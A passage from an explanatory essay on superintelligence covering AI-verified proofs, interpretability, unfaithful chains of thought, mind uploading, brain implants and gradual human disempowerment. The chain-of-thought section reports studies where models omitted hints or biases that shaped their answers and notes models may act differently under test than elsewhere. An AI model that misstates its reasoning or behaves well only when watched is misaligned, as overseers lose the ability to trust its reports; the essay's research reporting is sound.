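| Ten results from OpenAI (August) | All ten in Lean | A 249-page manuscript accompanied them |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI (September) | In Lean, but the code does not match the paper | Mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof in late October |
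| OpenAI's 372 families of results (October) | About 42% of the main results in Lean | At least one argument much shortened |
| Yang–Mills existence (October) | In Lean; five physicists checked the statement | The physicists do not claim to understand it fully |
| Riemann Hypothesis (November) | In Lean; several independent checkers accepted it | Partial explanations, with shorter versions in progress |

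Tao thinks that checking a result is only an early stage in making it useful. Someone must then write it up clearly, other mathematicians must absorb it into their own work, and eventually it must reach the textbooks in its most natural form. He calls that last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can do least to speed up. AI-written proofs can also be easy to read but hard to learn from when they present the hard and easy steps alike. A human author usually leaves signs of where the difficulty was, such as an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down.

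The physicist Adam Brown hopes that AI will eventually be better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. The Zagreb article suggests that this is possible. The explanations would still need checking, since a clear explanation can be wrong. Mathematicians can compare an explanation with a proof verified in Lean, but a doctor has no equivalent way to check a machine's explanation of its diagnosis.

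### Looking inside the network

People have not yet been able to see how a large neural network reaches its answers. Its developers can read every number in the network, but the numbers have no labels. In a language model with 100 billion of these numbers, an idea such as France or politeness involves many parts of the network, and each part plays a role in many ideas.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what these patterns mean. Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero shows that they can sometimes extract knowledge from a network that people can then use. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did simple tasks. When it added 36 and 59, one set of internal patterns estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer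 instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

The researchers' method gave a satisfying account of the model's behaviour for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and each took hours of human work, even when the question was only a few dozen words long. An AI agent can write many thousands of words in one job. Automated interpretability might close some of that gap, but people would then need to check the interpreting systems.

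### Why written reasoning can mislead

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, leaves out the calculations inside the network that produce each word, although it looks like an easier way to see what the model is doing. A model can therefore take a step without writing it down, or write down a step that has no effect on its answer. The account of carrying the one is a simple example, although the model gave it after doing the sum.

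In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. They gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A, then asked new questions. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and they gave plausible reasons for their choices without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

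These experiments used questions that a model could answer without much reasoning. On long, difficult tasks, a model often has to write down intermediate results to use them later, so the text is more likely to contain the steps that matter. Chains of thought have been very useful in practice. Wijk and colleagues, for example, relied on them to discover why agents attacked Hugging Face.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought may not remain useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's was harder to monitor. That is only one model, but future systems may not reason in words that people can read. Developers choose designs largely for performance, and a system that did more of its thinking internally might perform better.

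### Which loss would matter most

Mathematicians have already begun to lose the ability to follow machines' reasoning. They have shown they can recover some of it, but much more slowly than machines produce new results. If 100 teams of mathematicians each needed a month to absorb one family of results, OpenAI's October release alone would occupy them for almost four months. The model needed about three hours of computing for each result. In an intelligence explosion, this gap would widen with every generation of machines, and people might understand only the ideas of machines that newer ones had long since replaced.

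Not understanding the machines' work would be disappointing in mathematics but not dangerous, because a false proof fails the check. It would be worse in AI research. If people did not understand why a new training method worked, they could still measure whether it improved a model's scores, but they would not know what else it had changed. The scores would not be enough to find out, since a model can behave well in a test and differently elsewhere.

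Being unable to predict individual actions matters less, because people can accept surprising moves from a machine whose goals they know, as chess players have for decades. But they have to be right about the goals, and neither test results nor written reasoning can fully establish what those are. Interpretability could in principle provide more direct evidence, so being unable to see inside the machines is the most serious of the three problems. Unlike the length of a proof, it also limits what people can learn about machines they have already built.

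## Could humans be integrated into a world of superintelligent machines?

Humans could match superintelligent machines only by changing or replacing their brains. Nobody knows how to do this, or whether the people who tried it would survive. Humans could instead keep their brains and rely on property, votes and laws to protect their interests. This would work only if institutions kept serving people after machines took over most of the work.

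### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with more intelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans and machines have little to do with each other, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. In inferiority, they share a world, but humans are the lesser beings. In integration, humans become superintelligent themselves.

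Chalmers prefers integration. He compares isolation to a country shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly be much faster than people, and that it could make human lives much less significant. He would rather be the machines' equal even if they valued human happiness above everything else. This preference is open to question, because nearly everyone is already worse than somebody else at everything they do, and their lives do not seem pointless. Inferiority would be much worse, though, if the machines could also overrule people at will.

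Integration in Chalmers's sense means matching the machines, which would take more than education or better tools. Neurons send at most a few hundred signals a second, while the circuits on a chip switch billions of times, so he concludes that people who wanted to integrate would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually. They could replace the brain part by part, or scan it and run the result on a computer, and then enhance it. Chalmers adds that the resulting minds would have the advantage of starting with human values. Those values have faults, but people understand them well.

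### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil predicted that people would take this route. As Searle summarized the prediction in a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, people would have their brains scanned, move into electronic circuits and acquire new bodies built atom by atom. They could read a book in a few seconds. If an accident destroyed them, a stored copy would replace them. Kurzweil foresaw no conflict between humans and machines because "We will be software, not hardware".

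In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will connect the outer layer of the brain to remote computers. The artificial part of each mind would then gradually grow until it did most of the thinking. If machines became superintelligent before this technology arrived, humans would need the machines' help to catch up.

### Three ways to upload a brain

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and slice it into thin layers. They record the neurons and connections in each layer, then load this data into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The original brain is destroyed before the copy starts running. According to Chalmers, many people expect this to be the first uploading method that works.

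Gradual uploading happens while the person is alive and possibly awake. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron and learns to imitate it. Once the imitation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps relying on an outside computer, linked by radio, to do the computation. The process repeats until no biological neurons are left.

In non-destructive uploading, a scanner would record the brain in enough detail to build a working copy while leaving the original intact. Existing scanners are far too coarse for this. The smallest region that an ordinary scan of brain activity can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

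Chalmers also considers people who die before any of this is possible. They could have their brains frozen and leave instructions for a later upload, although nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information. He thinks a superintelligent machine might reconstruct someone from videos, writings and other people's memories. One difficulty is that the same records might fit the person's identical twin equally well.

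The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons keep changing in response to experience, so a copy made of fixed parts would not behave like a brain. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include these changes and the chemistry behind them. Including them would make uploading much harder, but he sees no obstacle in principle.

### Would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers uses gradual uploading to argue that an upload would be conscious. If each artificial neuron responds to every input exactly as the original did, the person's behaviour never changes, and at the end the upload still says it sees colours and feels pain. If the upload is not conscious, the person's consciousness must have either vanished at some step or faded over many.

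A sudden disappearance of consciousness is hard to believe, because it would mean that one neuron, or part of one, made the whole difference between a rich mental life and none. Fading would also be strange, because a person halfway through might see only in black and white but go on describing sunsets as before, sincerely convinced that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that consciousness continues throughout.

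Searle had already described what fading might be like in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. As silicon chips replace parts of a patient's brain, he starts to go blind. He wants to tell the doctors, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object in front of him. In this version, the patient notices the change but can't control what he says. Chalmers would ask how the patient could notice, since every part of the brain that could register a change works exactly as before.

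Chalmers's argument does not rule out fading, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain, for example, are blind but insist they can see. The argument still makes fading look unlikely, because Chalmers's patient reasons perfectly well, whereas these patients have damaged brains. No experiment on behaviour could settle the matter, because the patient would behave the same way whether or not his experience faded.

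In his reply to Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, Searle avoids this puzzle. He allowed that artificial parts might preserve consciousness by reproducing the brain's causal powers, but then the hardware would matter, and Kurzweil could no longer say that people are software. An artificial neuron might send the right signals without having those powers. Chalmers agrees that copying a thing's organization does not always copy its properties, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet. But he thinks consciousness is like computing, which a simulated computer really does.

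Chalmers also predicts that gradual uploading would convince most people, because friends and relatives with partly artificial brains would behave normally. He is probably right that it would convince them, but Searle pointed out that normal behavior is not evidence of consciousness, because anyone can write a program that prints "I am conscious".

### Would the upload be the same person?

An upload could be conscious without being the person who was uploaded. Someone's identical twin could have exactly the same thoughts and feelings but would still be someone else. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument about identity.

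He imagines a man called Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced with artificial parts every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that replacing 1% turns Dave into someone else, so Dave after one month is still Dave. The same is true of each later month. If each Dave is the same person as the next, the last one, whose brain is entirely artificial, is the original Dave.

Arguments of this form can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually there is no heap. Perhaps Dave likewise survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains is replaced over the years anyway, so the same reasoning might imply that we gradually die over the course of ordinary life.

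Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the replacement happens all at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers is less sure of this last step. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, a ship whose planks are replaced one by one seems to remain the same ship, but a replica built from scratch does not.

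The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider deny that people can survive either kind of uploading. They argue that an object has to follow a continuous path through space and time, and a person whose brain is destroyed in Australia while a copy starts up in the United States has not travelled through the places in between. Chalmers answers that Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in the 18th century, and that a decree could have moved it without taking it through the towns on the way. The example shows that some objects can jump, but people decide by convention where a university is, and a patient's fear of dying during the procedure isn't about a convention.

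Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has a similar break, at the moment the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into existence. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment. The new parts work together with the remaining brain from the start, so the system goes from 99% biological to 98% and so on, without ever stopping. Corabi and Schneider also object that someone could gradually upload one person to two places, and the two results could not both be that person. Chalmers says this would be like splitting a brain in two while its owner was awake, a hard case whose difficulty does not come from uploading.

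These replies are fairly convincing for gradual uploading. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends the resulting middle position that a person could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Brenner (2024) is more pessimistic and doubts that, on any account of what a person is, copying someone's mental states to a computer could move that person there.

### A thousand copies of one person

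Non-destructive uploading makes the doubt about copying much stronger. Suppose Dave walks out of the scanner and his copy wakes up in a computer. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave still owns Dave's house and that DigiDave is a newcomer with Dave's memories. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is odd to think that destroying BioDave would make DigiDave Dave.

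In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider recounts the plot of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any time, so he pays a company to move his mind into an android. After the scan, he is dismayed to find himself still lying in the machine. The android gets his legal identity and possessions, while the original Jake goes to spend the rest of his life on the moon.

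Schneider uses the story against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which remains while the water changes. Jake and the android have the same pattern, but one person cannot be two. She suggests also requiring a continuous path through space and time. Jake meets this requirement, but the android doesn't, and neither would any other scanned copy. In Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, she calls uploading "suicide".

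Kurzweil recognized that even one copy of a person raises a problem of identity. In The New York Review of Books, Searle asked him about a thousand copies, or a million: "Are they all me? Who gets to vote?" He also asked who would own the house and which of them would be married to his wife. These questions need legal answers even if philosophers never agree about identity. Letting every copy vote could allow a rich candidate to win an election by making enough copies of a supporter, but if no copy could vote, a society might create millions of conscious people without rights.

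Some philosophers try to avoid the difficulty by rejecting the idea that only one person can continue Dave's life. Parfit thought that when a person splits in two, neither resulting person is identical to the original, but the original still has what matters in survival. Chalmers considers this the best reply for an optimist about uploading. He also takes seriously the view that there are no deep facts about survival. On that view, people do not survive a night's sleep in the way they imagine, and uploading is nearly as good as waking up.

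Philosophers remain divided on whether a person would survive uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about a related case, a machine that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% the view that the person would die. A 2020 survey asked specifically about uploading, and just over half said the person would die, while a little over a quarter said the person would survive. Chalmers would choose gradual uploading if his only alternative were an increasingly slow biological life, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

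### How fast are brain implants?

Implants could connect people to machines without raising the question of whether the person survives, since the brain stays where it is. Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink partly so that humans could keep up with AI. In the best results so far, implants have let people with paralysis approach ordinary human speeds.

| Implant | Electrodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
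| University of California, San Francisco (2023) | 253 | 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong |
| University of California, Davis (2024) | 256 | About 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words right |
| Neuralink's first patient (2024) | 1,024 | 8 bits a second when moving a cursor |

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Neuralink said its own engineers reached about 10 bits a second with an ordinary mouse. Some of the threads carrying the electrodes pulled out of its patient's brain, but he later reached 8 bits a second because the company improved the software that interpreted the remaining signals. The number of electrodes is therefore a poor guide to how fast someone can communicate.

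Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. Their simplest example is a typist working at 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for speech, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of it. At 10 bits a second, a hundred years of behaviour would come to about four gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

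By the measure used for the typist, an implant's 78 words a minute is about 6.5 bits a second before allowing for errors, which is already within a factor of two of the 10-bit limit. If the brain can only make decisions at 10 bits a second, a million electrodes would not help a healthy person say much more, and Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk could communicate just as fast by telephone.

Their estimate counts only the choices that matter to a task, and critics object that it leaves out most of what the brain does, such as controlling dozens of muscles at once. An implant might tap some of that activity, or pass on half-formed ideas that would take long to put into words. Nobody has shown that either would let a person think faster. For now, an implant could make consulting a machine more convenient, but the machine would still do the extra thinking.

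An upload could get around the limit, because a computer that ran a brain a thousand times faster would presumably raise the brain's 10 bits a second to 10,000. Chalmers therefore expects people who want to keep pace to abandon the biological brain, but they would first have to copy it, which would be difficult.

### How much of a brain can anyone copy?

The largest complete brain that scientists had mapped by 2025, neuron by neuron, belonged to a fruit fly.

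| Brain or piece of brain | Neurons | Connections mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | All, in 2023 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 | All, in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, in 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, in 2024 |

A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Scanning the cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so scanning one in the same way would produce around 1.7 billion terabytes.

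Reproducing a brain also takes more than a map of its connections. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for four decades and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does, because the diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes. The fly map has been more useful. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation with very simple model neurons, which correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming.

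Brain simulations can be much larger than brain maps. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported one with 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, running on 14,012 graphics processors. Its connections came from brain scans that show only the main pathways, so it didn't reproduce the brain's detailed wiring or contain anyone's memories, both of which an upload needs.

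Forecasts of when brain emulation will be possible differ widely. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that it might be possible within decades. Chalmers was more cautious, allowing the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he called these estimates "seat-of-the-pants". A superintelligent machine might develop the technology far sooner. But if AI becomes superintelligent within a few decades, as many researchers now think possible, humans will probably not be ready to upload themselves when it does.

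### Staying in charge with an ordinary brain

People may not need to match machines to live well alongside them. Shareholders control companies whose technology they could not build, and voters choose governments without understanding tax law. Humans could keep similar roles as owners, voters, workers and overseers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these roles are less secure than they look. Economies and states treat people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states depend on people to do nearly everything. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If machines did the work better and more cheaply, people could lose their influence even if no machine rebelled and machines' abilities never jumped suddenly.

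Work is the simplest example. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, their wages would go to whoever owned the machines. Companies that insisted on human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs that machines might soon take, which would make the replacement easier.

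Owners would do better, at least at first. Someone with shares in AI companies could grow rich without working, and governments could give everyone an income or a stake. Kulveit and colleagues call the danger in this case relative disempowerment. If household spending grew by 5% a year while the whole economy grew by 30%, after ten years people could buy 63% more than before, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 70% to about 8%. Most of what the economy produced would be for machines. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people in a rich economy can't afford food.

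Votes might also come to matter less. Historically, governments needed citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, which gave citizens bargaining power. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their people, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become like them. Even dictators need police and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would follow orders, so the state would also have less to fear from a revolt.

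Human overseers would struggle to keep up with the machines. If an AI system wrote 50 words a second, day and night, and a person could carefully read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, it would take 36 people just to read its output. People could use other AI systems to do the reading, but would then have to trust those systems. A company could also save time and money by checking less.

Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures would reinforce one another. Voters might push for laws to protect jobs, for example, but companies enriched by AI could spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against them. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not solve the problem, because owners might still want to replace people. They add that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent this.

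### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance and includes many feedback loops that worsen disempowerment but hardly any that would slow it down. In his view, large groups of people who lost their jobs or independence would organize, as people have done before when technology threatened their livelihoods. He uses "social singularity" to mean the upheaval that the mere expectation of superintelligence might cause, a looser use of "singularity" than Chalmers's.

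His historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting success. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's screenwriters did much better in 2023, when they went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed writers, and a strike by people nobody needs would have no such effect. The screenwriters' victory therefore fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument as well as Jedlička's.

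Resistance would therefore work best early, while people still had something to withhold. Jedlička notes that choices can become locked in. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and such choices can last long after the reasons for them have gone. People might similarly use their influence now to secure rights that would be hard to remove later, such as a public share in AI companies or a rule that only humans can command soldiers.

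Some evidence suggests that institutions can outlast the need that created them. Norway has been rich in oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. In many countries, retired people vote in large numbers and so receive large pensions, even though they no longer work. Neither case is conclusive, because Norway still depends on its workers, and people of working age support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. But both are evidence against the idea that a state stops serving people as soon as it no longer needs them.

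Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, China's government controls its companies tightly, and the United States leaves more to the market. Some societies could protect human roles and serve as an example to the rest. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries compete, and that those that kept humans in charge might fall behind economically or militarily. The strength of this pressure depends on how much human control would hold a country back. Most countries could accept growth of 29% instead of 30%, but few would accept half the growth for long without an agreement that also bound their rivals.

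Trustworthy AI systems might help with such an agreement. An assistant loyal to its user could warn her that a new law would weaken her position, and millions of people with such assistants could organize more easily than they can now. Kulveit and colleagues are right that loyal machines would not be enough, because the assistants working for companies and governments would be loyal too, and might have far more computing power. But their argument describes what happens if nobody intervenes successfully. It gives good reasons to expect pressure towards disempowerment, but much weaker reasons to think disempowerment is inevitable.

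### Able, allowed and willing

Humans can't currently join the machines, and an implant that only made it easier to consult a machine would not change this. Uploading a person's mind might, if the upload is conscious and is the same person as the original.

Even if uploading were possible, humans might need permission to join. If machines became superintelligent before people could upload, humans might be able to join only if the machines wanted them to. If uploading came first, governments and companies would decide who could upload and on what terms. Whoever ran an upload's computer could pause the upload, copy it or slow it down. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson predicted that employers would make huge numbers of copies of the most productive uploads, and that competition would drive their wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Such uploads would be fully part of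 the new economy but have very little power in it.

Some people would not want to join the machines even if they could. They might doubt that they would survive, have religious objections, or like having a body that gets tired and hungry. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the usual reasons for joining conflict. People want to become superhuman so that they can enjoy it themselves, which makes sense only if survival is a deep fact beyond any pattern of memories and thoughts. But they expect uploading to work because they think a person is just such a pattern. This is a real problem for someone who hopes to live forever, but less of one for someone who would upload to finish a project or look after her children, since a good enough copy could do either.

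People might also find it hard to stay human. If employers preferred enhanced workers, people would have to accept enhancement or lose their jobs, just as companies that insisted on human staff would lose business. Those who still refused would remain in the position Chalmers calls inferiority, and how well they lived would depend on whether their property and votes still mattered.
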